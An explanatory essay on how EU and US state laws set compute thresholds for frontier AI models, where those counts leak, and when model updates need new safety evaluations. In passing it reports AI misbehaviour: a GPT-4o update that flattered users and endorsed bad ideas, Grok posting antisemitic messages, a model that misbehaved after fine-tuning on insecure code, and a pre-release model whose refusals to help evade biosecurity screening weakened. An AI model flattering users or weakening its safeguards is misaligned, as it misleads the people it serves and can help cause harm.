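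The American laws define a frontier model more rigidly. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that all three set the threshold at 10²⁶. New York originally also required the computation to cost more than $100 million, but Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that an amendment dropped this condition. The amended law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, the same test California uses to define a large developer. A firm can't change its revenue by redesigning a model, so the revenue test doesn't distort design, but it leaves out small firms with dangerous models.

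### Estimating a model's training compute

For most language models, a simple approximation is enough:

*training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens*

Tokens are the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that the model processes. For each token, every active parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and four more when the developer corrects it. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a sparse model uses only some of them, and Erben and colleagues count only those.

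| | Dense model | Sparse model |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 100 billion | 1 trillion |
| Active parameters | 100 billion | 50 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Training compute | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Both models fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Counting all of the sparse model's parameters would give 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is above every threshold now in use. That would overstate the arithmetic twentyfold, because the inactive parameters are not used to process a given token. But they still let the model store more, so a sparse model tends to be more capable than a dense one trained with the same computation. Developers would build sparse models even without regulation, since they are cheaper to train and run.

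The dense model is close enough to the threshold that the choice of method could determine which side it falls on. A developer can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. For example, 10,000 chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed, perform 10²⁵ operations in 29 days.

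Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. If the hardware estimate for the dense model were higher by that factor, it would be 1.26 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. They recommend that developers report both figures and take the geometric mean, here about 1.06 × 10²⁵. The Commission instead lets providers use any method they believe is accurate to within 30 per cent. That is reasonable for a model at 10²⁴ or 10²⁶, but near the threshold a regulator should ask for both estimates.

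The formula also has to cover all of the training. If the developer of the dense model uses 20% more compute to train it to reason, the total rises to 1.08 × 10²⁵. The EU treats everything a provider does to a model after its main training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the provider has to keep counting compute after release.

### What a simple count misses

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that can raise a model's abilities without a matching rise in the compute counted toward a threshold. It discusses the AI Act, a federal executive order that is no longer in force, and a California bill that the governor had already vetoed. The state laws in the table came later.

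| Technique | What a simple count can miss | Proposed counting rule | Adopted so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Training after the main run | Add it once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, in one step or several | The EU and the three states count later training, without the 15% floor |
| Reuse of an earlier model | Computation that went into the earlier model | Cover the new model if the earlier one was above the threshold, or lower the threshold up to tenfold | New York adopted a version and repealed it; the EU counts part of the computation |
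| Model expansion | The smaller model's training, and the savings from building on it | Lower the threshold to 5 × 10²⁴ in the EU and 5 × 10²⁵ in the US | The EU adds the earlier training; no law lowers the threshold |
| Computation at the time of use | Extra work on each request | Convert it into equivalent training compute | None |

The 15 per cent figure for fine-tuning comes from a scaling law. Pistillo and Villalobos took a 2 per cent fall in prediction error as the smallest improvement that can be distinguished from chance, and calculated that achieving it takes 14.4 per cent more training compute. They wanted a minimum because most fine-tuning uses less than 1 per cent of a model's original compute, and regulators couldn't track tens of thousands of small changes.

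A minimum would also protect some safety work. Suppose a developer has used 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and is considering another 2 × 10²³ to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Under the EU's count, this training would take the model over the threshold, which gives the developer a reason to skip it. An exemption for safety training would be hard to police because the same techniques can make a model both safer and more capable, as Erben and colleagues warn. The EU does exclude evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, so more testing doesn't bring a model closer to the threshold.

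But a 15 per cent floor may exclude the training that matters most. In a 2025 essay with writers from Google DeepMind, the research group Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which had additional training in reasoning and more time to answer. GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on hard science questions and o1 scored 77 per cent. Epoch AI guesses that the reasoning training took less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's main run. If that is right, the proposed rule would not have counted it. The EU and state approach of adding all such training is safer, although a tenth more compute still looks like a minor change.

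### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student can be nearly as good with much less computation. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early language model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with about 3 per cent of the training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that related techniques, in which a trained model helps another learn by trial and error, can reduce compute by up to a factor of ten.

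The European Commission counts the computation the teacher uses to generate unpublished training data, even data the developer later discards, but not the computation used to train the teacher. Suppose a teacher with 500 billion active parameters generates 5 trillion tokens for the sparse model in the earlier example. Generating them takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 5 × 10²⁴ in total. Adding the student's own 6 × 10²⁴ gives 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. If the developer published the data, it wouldn't have to count the computation used to generate it, because regulators couldn't tell the text apart from other public text.

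There are good reasons to exclude a teacher model's training compute from a student model's total. One teacher may have a hundred students, and adding its full training compute to each student's total would put many weak models over the threshold. A student's developer may also be unable to find out how much compute another firm used to train the teacher.

New York's original law covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the student model's computation cost more than $5 million, according to a client alert on JD Supra. Applying the rule required knowing whether the teacher model was above the threshold, but not adding up its compute. The $5 million minimum exempted hobbyists and most university researchers. On 27 March 2026, the governor signed the amendment that removed the rule, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The change makes compliance simpler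 by aligning New York with California, but the repealed rule dealt with distillation better.

The state laws partly make up for this by regulating developers as well as models. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a frontier model or starts to train one. A firm that trains a teacher model with more than 10²⁶ operations is therefore a frontier developer even if it sells only the student model distilled from it. Another firm that distils the same teacher may not be a frontier developer.

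Pistillo and Villalobos also propose dividing the threshold by ten for distilled models. This would catch that second firm, but the evidence for it is weak. Some of their examples give the distilled model's size rather than its compute, and one comparison found a reduction of only 60 per cent. Dividing by ten in every case would treat all distilled models as if they had benefited as much as the best ones.

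### Larger models and longer answers

Model expansion adds new, untrained parameters to a small trained model. The larger model learns faster than it would from scratch, and the studies that Pistillo and Villalobos cite found compute savings of 20 to 76 per cent. A developer might therefore need only 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that would otherwise have taken 10²⁵. The EU's rule adds the compute behind any weights the developer reuses, which covers cases where two stages are each below the threshold but exceed it together. The rule doesn't account for the compute that expansion saves. Lowering the threshold would account for it, but the regulator would have to pick one figure from a wide range of possible savings.

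Merging models raises the opposite problem. If a developer merges ten models that each took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the sum is 2 × 10²⁵, though the result may be only slightly better than the best of the ten. For some merges like this, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, but they accept that a developer could use this rule to hide computation. The Commission chose the sum, which is harder to abuse but may discourage a technique that isn't especially dangerous.

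The last gap is computation used after training. A model can produce many attempts at a problem and select the best, or reason at length before it answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much computation on each request can substitute for about 100 times as much training computation. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might then perform like one trained with 10²⁶. They would treat such a model as having crossed the threshold.

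No law has adopted a threshold that counts the computation a model uses to answer a request, and one would be hard to write. Customers may decide how much computation the model uses, so the count could differ between customers and change after release. A workable rule might count the maximum computation the provider allows per request. Pistillo and Villalobos doubted that many developers would replace training with computation at the time of use to avoid a rule, since they would pay for that computation again with every request. Developers have nonetheless made long reasoning a normal feature, because customers will pay for better answers.

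### The one-third rule for modified models

A company that modifies someone else's model may become responsible for it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the company becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Suppose a model took 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which puts it in the systemic-risk class. A company that modifies it becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of that compute, or 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that trains it further on legal documents with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP doesn't become a provider. With 9 × 10²⁴ it would, and it would have to notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic-risk models. If the original had been an ordinary general-purpose model, the company would have had to document only its own modification.

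The rule uses a fraction because the same amount of new data takes more computation on a larger model. The Commission acknowledges that few companies come near a third, so for now most have nothing to do under the rule. But some small modifications are dangerous. A company can remove a model's safety training with a tiny amount of computation, well below the one-third criterion. That criterion is only indicative, however, and the underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

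If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ for a systemic-risk model. The company in the example, with its 5 × 10²⁴, would become a provider merely because the original developer kept its figure secret. The European Commission's FAQ includes computational resources in the documentation that providers keep for the authorities, but not in its list of what customers receive. Requiring providers to tell customers the figure would solve this at almost no cost.

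The guidelines don't explain how to treat successive modifications. Suppose three companies, one after another, each add 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the same model:

| Stage | Added, as a share of the original | Total added so far | Provider if judged alone? | Provider if additions are summed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 29% | 29% | No | No |
| Second company | 29% | 58% | No | Yes |
| Third company | 29% | 88% | No | Yes |

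It is also unclear which model counts as the original for the second company. If it is the version the company received, the permitted amount grows with each modification. Three successive modifications, each adding one third of the total compute so far, would multiply that total by about 2.4 without creating a new provider.

Pistillo and Villalobos's wording for fine-tuning, which covers additions made in one instance or in the aggregate, would be a good template. It is easy to apply when one company modifies a model several times, since that company has all the records. When a second company modifies the model, it needs to know what the first did, and holding it responsible for the total may seem unfair if it contributed only half. The Commission could require each company to pass on a running total, and limit the documentation required of the new provider to what it can reasonably know.

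Another gap exists just below the systemic-risk threshold. If a company adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the dense model from the earlier example, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁵. But the addition is only 22 per cent of the original, so the company isn't a provider under the one-third criterion, and the original developer isn't responsible for someone else's training. The guidelines should state that a modifier also becomes a provider if its work takes a model over 10²⁵ FLOP.

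### Is compute still a useful filter?

Erben and colleagues call compute the best available proxy before deployment and would use it to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination. Like other defenders of compute thresholds, they don't claim that compute measures danger. Such a filter can be crude if someone properly examines the models it selects and has another way to reach those it misses. The EU can reach missed models through its power to designate models below the threshold. The state definitions include no such power, so errors in their compute count matter more.

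Critics argue that a compute threshold misses more and more of the models it should catch. According to Epoch AI, the main training run made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. Since then developers have come to rely on distillation, synthetic data, reward models and reasoning training, and total compute has become a weaker guide to a model's abilities. Tools such as web search also add abilities without any training. Google DeepMind has an interest in how regulators count compute, but the comparisons don't depend on that interest, and even this essay concludes that compute remains useful for deciding which models to scrutinise.

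The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, also objects that a threshold encourages developers to fit their models under it without making them less dangerous. The incentive exists, but it probably has little effect on the leading developers. They want efficient training anyway, and they have tended to use the savings to train larger models rather than to cut their budgets. A firm that kept its best model below 10²⁵ FLOP to avoid an EU evaluation would risk falling behind competitors that didn't. The threshold is more likely to influence a second-tier firm whose next model would be close to it.

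Much of the disagreement is about the threshold's purpose. Regulators need to lower it as training becomes more efficient if it is meant to catch every model above a fixed level of ability, but raise it as the largest models grow if it is meant to pick out only the most advanced ones. The AI Act fits the second purpose better, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. But a model that could help someone build a weapon in 2024 can still do so after better models appear. Unless defences have improved, raising the threshold exempts such models from scrutiny while the danger remains.

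Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶, mainly to keep the regulator from being overwhelmed by older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They also suggested reviewing the threshold twice a year or setting it at a fraction, such as a tenth, of the compute used in the largest known training run. A moving threshold would stay relevant, but a developer starting a training run might not know whether its model will be covered at release. The regulator could solve this by applying the threshold in force on the day training starts.

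### Official revisions and evidence of avoidance

According to Pistillo and Villalobos, about 20 models had crossed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2024, and none was known to have crossed 10²⁶. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pressed the Commission to raise the threshold to reduce the burden on their own firms. The Commission can raise it by itself, through a delegated act.

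In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ in the coming months. The Commission gained the power to fine providers in August, and by early December the threshold had apparently not changed. The clearest official revision of 2026 is therefore New York's, which removed a counting rule.

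No developer is publicly known to have chosen a design to stay below a compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos describe what the rules would allow but report no actual case. Erben and colleagues found no evidence that combining models would become a common way to avoid the thresholds, though they expect any definition of compute to create some incentive to comply only on paper.

This is weak evidence that avoidance doesn't happen. Developers rarely publish their training compute, and outsiders haven't seen the kind of internal documents that revealed Boeing's and Edison's motives. Even a cluster of models just below 10²⁵ would be hard to interpret, because distilling a model or making it sparse also saves a firm money on every request it serves.

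## Deciding when a new model release needs a new evaluation

Developers keep changing a model after it crosses a compute threshold. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a long safety document for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and released Fable 5.2 ten weeks later. Between such releases, developers retrain models, connect them to new tools, rewrite their instructions and let them compute for longer. Developers would spend most of the year waiting for results if every change needed a full evaluation, but without any new evaluations, the last one would soon describe a model that is no longer in use.

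### What counts as a new model

A version number doesn't reliably show how much a model has changed, because the developer chooses it. Under the EU guidelines described earlier, everything a developer does after the main training run begins belongs to the same model. GPT-6.2 would therefore be the same model as GPT-6 if OpenAI made it by training GPT-6 further, and a new model if OpenAI started a new main training run, but outsiders usually can't tell which OpenAI did.

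One model can also have two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable because it has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, but organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, makes it less important whether a release counts as "new". Its Safety and Security chapter describes how developers of systemic-risk models can meet their duties under the AI Act. The Code is voluntary, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Before a release, a signatory carries out a full risk assessment and gives a Model Report to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models. The signatory must justify in the report why the risks are acceptable, and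 must update it whenever something materially undermines that justification, whatever the release is called.

| Change | Treatment under the Code |
|---|---|
| Further training after release | Listed as a possible reason to update |
| Access to additional tools | Listed |
| More computation for each answer | Listed |
| New uses, or integration into other products | Listed |
| A serious incident involving this model or a similar one | Listed |
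| New standing instructions (the "system prompt") | Not listed, but a material change in the model's behaviour is |

A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish a new full assessment before release. A change that only makes the model safer doesn't undermine the justification, so the Code doesn't discourage safety improvements the way FDA's rules discourage improvements to pump alarms.

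The list of changes that call for a new evaluation should include changes to a system's instructions. In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, posted antisemitic messages for about 16 hours. xAI blamed an update that had brought back old instructions and said the underlying language model was not the cause.

### The "similarly safe or safer" provision

A developer has fewer duties under the Code if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk. The Code names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A model could therefore qualify as similarly safe for biological risks but not for cyberattacks.

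A safe reference model has to meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter was published, or it has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report.
2. The developer knows enough about its design, abilities, behaviour and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models. For another firm's model, the assumption holds only if the developer has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters.
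3. The developer has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is unacceptable.

The first condition is generous to older models, because one released before July 2025 can meet it without any assessment.

The developer then compares the new model with the reference:

1. **Scenarios.** After looking for risks, the developer doesn't reasonably foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
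2. **Scores.** The new model scores no higher than the reference on every relevant "light-weight" benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
3. **Other differences.** The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, behaviour, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think it has increased.

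It must also allow a safety margin for measurement errors and for anything it doesn't know about the reference. A model that qualifies is exempt from these duties:

- **External evaluation.** The developer doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk before release.
- **Access after release.** It doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards, to study that risk.
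- **Regular updates.** It doesn't have to update the Model Report every six months, a duty that otherwise applies to its most capable models. For this exemption, the model must qualify for every identified risk.
- **Publication.** It doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report. If all its models qualify, it doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety framework either.

The publication clause doesn't specify whether a model must qualify for every risk or only one. Requiring it to qualify for every one makes more sense, since a summary covers all the risks.

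The developer still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks, evaluate the model internally and justify the comparison in the Model Report. But the AI Office may be the only outside body that sees that justification. Independent evaluators, who might dispute the choice of benchmarks, have no role before release and may not be given anything to review afterwards.

### How it differs from a medical predicate

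The provision resembles 510(k) clearance, but the Code addresses the risk that a new model will be more capable than the earlier one, whereas medical reviewers worry that a new device will perform worse than its predicate.

| | 510(k) clearance | "Similarly safe or safer" |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | FDA, before sale | The developer, subject to later challenge by the AI Office |
| Possible references | Any legally marketed device, including a competitor's | Mostly the developer's own models |
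| Products older than the rule | Allowed | Allowed |
| What is compared | Intended use, technology and performance | Ways of causing harm, benchmark scores and known differences |
| If the reference proves unsafe | The later device normally stays cleared | The developer has six months to find another reference or complete the full process |
| What the public sees | A summary of the comparison | Possibly nothing |

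The six-month rule is an improvement. If FDA had had one, makers of devices with recalled predicates would have had to defend those devices again. But FDA's process is better in that an outsider makes the decision and the public can read some of the reasons.

The Code is less clear on whether developers can chain comparisons. Suppose model A has had a full assessment, and the developer releases model B as similarly safe, without external evaluation, then wants to use B as the reference for model C. When a reference loses its status, the Code requires the developer to complete the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process. This implies that B never went through the full process, so it can't be a reference. The developer could reply that B went through everything the Code required.

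The stricter reading fits the text better, but the Code doesn't prohibit chains outright. If chains were allowed, small gains in a dangerous skill such as hacking could add up, as small losses can along a chain of predicates. The AI Office could prevent this by stating that developers must compare C with A. A full assessment of C would also solve the problem, because the developer would have to show that C's risk is acceptable, not merely close to an earlier model's.

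The provision will rarely help with a developer's best new model, which is meant to score higher than the last one. It is more useful for smaller models and for versions with extra safeguards. If Anthropic has fully assessed Mythos, it can reasonably treat Fable as similarly safe or safer because Fable is the same model with stronger safeguards, but it couldn't use an assessment of Fable to show that Mythos is as safe.

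### Disclosure under state law

California and New York regulate what developers publish about a release. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers can include all this in a system card, the document in which they usually report a model's tests and risks.

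Neither the bill nor its New York counterpart defines "substantially modified". A large developer must instead explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require disclosure. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same trigger but requires the developer to describe its approach in the framework "in detail". Cooley notes that New York's original law did not require a transparency report and that the amendment copied that requirement from California. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has the same trigger and adds annual independent audits, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

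The developer defines what triggers its own review. A narrow definition means fewer reports, so a competitor with a broader one does more work for the same kind of update. But the developer has to publish its definition and follow it. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million the first time it fails to comply with its own framework, and up to $3 million for later failures. If the developer materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. An auditor can therefore check whether the developer narrowed its definition shortly before a release.

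These laws don't directly require a new evaluation. A large developer has to report the assessments its framework calls for, so if the framework calls for none after a certain kind of update, the report can be very short.

### The triggers in company frameworks

The developers' frameworks have moved from numerical triggers towards judgement. Early versions used "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method halves the computation needed for the same result, effective compute doubles for a given amount of training compute.

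| Company | Early trigger | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: every fourfold increase in effective compute, or every three months | 2024: a fourfold increase, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. 2026: risk reports every three to six months, with an update for a significantly more capable model |
| OpenAI | 2023: every doubling of effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | 2025: every frontier model released outside the company; significant changes in how an existing model is deployed; small updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability |
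| Google DeepMind | 2024: an aim to evaluate at every sixfold increase, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress | 2025: the first outside release of a new frontier model; later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the frameworks with the Code. It lists OpenAI's April 2025 version and Google DeepMind's September 2025 version as current in November 2025. Anthropic replaced its version in February 2026 and has changed the new one since. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and changes to the dates that each report covers. If a threshold changes between two reports, a reader can't tell from the ratings alone whether a difference comes from the model or from the new threshold.

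The companies had good reason to give up numerical thresholds, because a model can improve a great deal through reasoning training that adds little compute, as OpenAI's o1 did. But relying on judgement is also difficult. OpenAI's framework covers small updates with "unexpectedly significant" gains, which the company can't identify until it has tested for them. The Code handles this better by requiring automated tests at trigger points the developer chooses in advance, such as a set time, an amount of compute or a wider group of users.

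The Code may also make the frameworks more alike. METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, offers a template for developers to adapt, with a section on similarly safe or safer models.

### Three releases

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later.

| Release | What the developer published | How it described the release |
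|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No system card; some safety test results a month later | "Not a frontier model" |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | A full system card | An upgrade to existing models |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | A full system card | A "new frontier model" |

OpenAI told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 wouldn't get a system card because it wasn't a frontier model. When the model reached ChatGPT in May, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, added that it introduced no new ways of interacting with the model and wasn't more intelligent than o3, which already had a system card.

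This is essentially a "similarly safe" argument. It is reasonable, but OpenAI didn't show the comparison. It also released GPT-4.1 two days before o3 and its system card. GPT-4.1 was clearly more capable than GPT-4o, the model it was meant to improve on. It solved 55 per cent of the problems in a standard programming test, while GPT-4o solved 33 per cent. Independent researchers soon reported that GPT-4.1 was also more likely than GPT-4o to misbehave after fine-tuning on insecure code, which a ranking by intelligence wouldn't reveal.

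Under today's rules, OpenAI's reason would no longer be enough. California defines a frontier model by its training compute, so a new model above 10²⁶ operations needs a transparency report even if the same company sells a better one. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.1's compute, which may well fall below that threshold. Under the Code, GPT-4.1 could even serve as a reference model because it was on the market before July 2025, provided OpenAI had no reasonable grounds to think the model's risks were unacceptable.

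Anthropic and OpenAI still published system cards when the version number changed only slightly. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's system card, covers the card's sections on biological threats, cyberattacks and the model's behaviour as an agent, as well as a METR report on the model's capabilities. The card presents alignment risk, the danger that the model acts against its developers' intentions, as a "delta", or change since the last assessment. This avoids repetition, but readers need the earlier assessment to follow it.

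A point release can also change a risk rating. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic could have missed the increased risk if it had checked only whether the new model scored higher, because the evidence came from how models had behaved.

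OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as its model for the hardest projects and Sol as a more efficient one for everyday work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on release day, 17 November, covers both. It rates both models "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biological and chemical capabilities, but only Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Two models with the same version number can therefore differ on one risk and match on others, which supports the Code's approach of comparing them risk by risk.

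OpenAI also documents smaller releases. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers one model, and its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers a revision of two others. Both report new tests of hallucinations and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), among other things. An addendum is a sensible form for a modified model, as long as it identifies which results are new and which come from the original.

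The best evidence on whether such releases need outside evaluators comes from the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. SecureBio found mixed changes in biological capability compared with earlier models, not a clear jump. On capability alone, OpenAI might have been able to argue that the new model was about as safe as earlier ones. But an early version, tested without the separate filters that normally surround the model, rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. Earlier models tested the same way, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused much more often. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request.

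The public was probably not in much danger, since the versions with full safeguards refused throughout. But the model's own refusals are a backup if the filters fail, and they had weakened without any large change in capability. The Code's third test covers differences in safeguards, but only those the developer knows about or has reasonable grounds to suspect. OpenAI might have found this weakening internally. Still, the exemption from external evaluation would be safer if developers had to run a short test of safeguards before relying on it.

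### Previews, comparison sites and live tests

Many people may use a model before its official release. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and soon opened it to anyone with a free account. It published a model card, its version of a system card, about three weeks after the launch. Google explained that the first release was "experimental".

California and New York count a model as deployed when a developer makes it available to third parties for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. They exclude access given primarily to develop or evaluate the model. SecureBio's early access clearly fits this exclusion, but access that customers pay for and use in their work probably doesn't, even if the developer calls it a preview.

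Public comparison sites are harder to classify as testing or release. On LMArena, visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. OpenAI tested GPT-4o there anonymously before its launch in May 2024. The developer's purpose is evaluation, but visitors can still use the answers, and a dangerous answer would be as dangerous as it would be after launch. The developer may also test a variant it never releases, in which case the votes are a poor guide to the model it does release.

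If a service has 500 million users, a live test on a random 1 per cent of them reaches 5 million people, most of whom don't know they are taking part. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines real-world testing for AI systems, so it is unclear how the exclusion applies to a general-purpose model. CERRE found the same uncertainty about live tests of high-risk systems.

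Legislators could deal with all three cases by limiting how many people may use a model, and for how long, before it counts as released. A developer could still test a model on a few thousand volunteers without a full report. Models that only the developer's staff use are a separate problem. Both states partly address it by requiring large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

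### The case against evaluating every update

Developers argue that a full evaluation of every small update would waste effort. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most model evaluations. A developer that released ten updates a year and evaluated them one after another would need 200 working days, which is most of the working year. Qualified evaluators are also scarce enough that the Code lets developers proceed without one if an early search fails, as long as they account for the extra uncertainty. Evaluating minor updates leaves these experts less time for models that might be dangerous.

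Much of the repeated testing also finds nothing new. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) skipped many results because they looked exactly as expected, though they belonged in the card in case something went wrong. The Code partly allows for this, since developers needn't repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

The argument is weaker for tests that take little work to run. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. The model had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a live test, where users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had thought its behaviour slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The update wasn't a new model, and a rule requiring re-evaluation only when capability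 increases would not have applied to it. A full evaluation for biological weapons would not have detected the flattery, but scoring a few hundred conversations for it might have.

Outside tests can also take less than 20 days. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November, 11 days before the launch. It worked this quickly partly because it had already built its tests for earlier models.

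## Checking whether a rule has shaped a design

A developer may skip an evaluation because an update is too small to need one, or may have kept the update small to avoid the evaluation, and the release looks the same in both cases. To find out more, an auditor can count the products near the regulatory line, trace which earlier products this one was built from, read the developer's internal documents, or test the product in conditions the developer didn't choose.

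### Counting products near the line

If makers redesign products to avoid a review, an unusual number will end up just on the favourable side of the line. Economists call this bunching. To measure it, an auditor has to estimate how many products would be there without the rule:

1. Sort the products into bands of equal width, using whatever the rule measures, and count the products in each band.
2. Set aside the bands next to the line, since the rule may have affected them.
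3. Fit a smooth curve to the other bands and use it to predict the counts in the bands set aside.
4. Subtract the prediction from the actual count. The difference just below the line is the excess mass.

Suppose a rule requires review for machines that weigh 100 kilograms or more. The figures are invented.

| Weight in kilograms | Products expected | Products found | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
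| 85 to 90 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| 90 to 95 | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| 95 to 100 | 20 | 32 | +12 |
| 100 to 105 | 18 | 9 | −9 |
| 105 to 110 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 110 to 115 | 14 | 14 | 0 |

The excess mass is 12 products, or 60 per cent of the expected number. If counts vary randomly around 20, a count of 32 or more would occur about once in 120 tries. The true probability is somewhat higher, because the 20 is an estimate and real counts never fit a curve this neatly. The gap above the line also suggests that makers moved about nine machines across it, and not just that buyers like machines of 95 to 100 kilograms.

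The auditor still can't tell which 12 of the 32 machines the rule affected, or whether those 12 are less safe. The method worked well for Japanese cars, which bunched just past the weight steps, because the market was large and engineers have no reason other than the rule to prefer 1,266 kilograms to 1,265.

This check works badly for frontier AI models, because developers release only a few each year. Suppose two models would normally fall just below a compute threshold in a year, and the rule again adds 60 per cent, so the auditor should expect about three. Even if the rule had no effect, chance alone would produce three or more in about one year in three. To keep false alarms below 5 per cent, the auditor would have to count only six or more models as evidence, and would then detect a real 60 per cent increase only about one time in ten. If 20 products were expected instead, the auditor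 could keep the same limit on false alarms and detect the increase about seven times in ten.

Pooling several years of models would help, but chips and training methods change over that time. Outsiders also have to estimate most models' compute, and their errors can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

A cluster of models just below a threshold could also have an ordinary commercial cause. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips took 29 days to perform 10²⁵ operations. A developer that rents those chips for four weeks will finish at about 9.7 × 10²⁴, just below the EU threshold, even if it never considered the AI Act. The savings from distillation and sparse designs could have the same effect. An auditor can check whether the cluster existed before the rule, and whether it moves if the regulator changes the threshold, since that change wouldn't by itself alter rental periods or chip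 prices.

### Tracing ancestry and repeated changes

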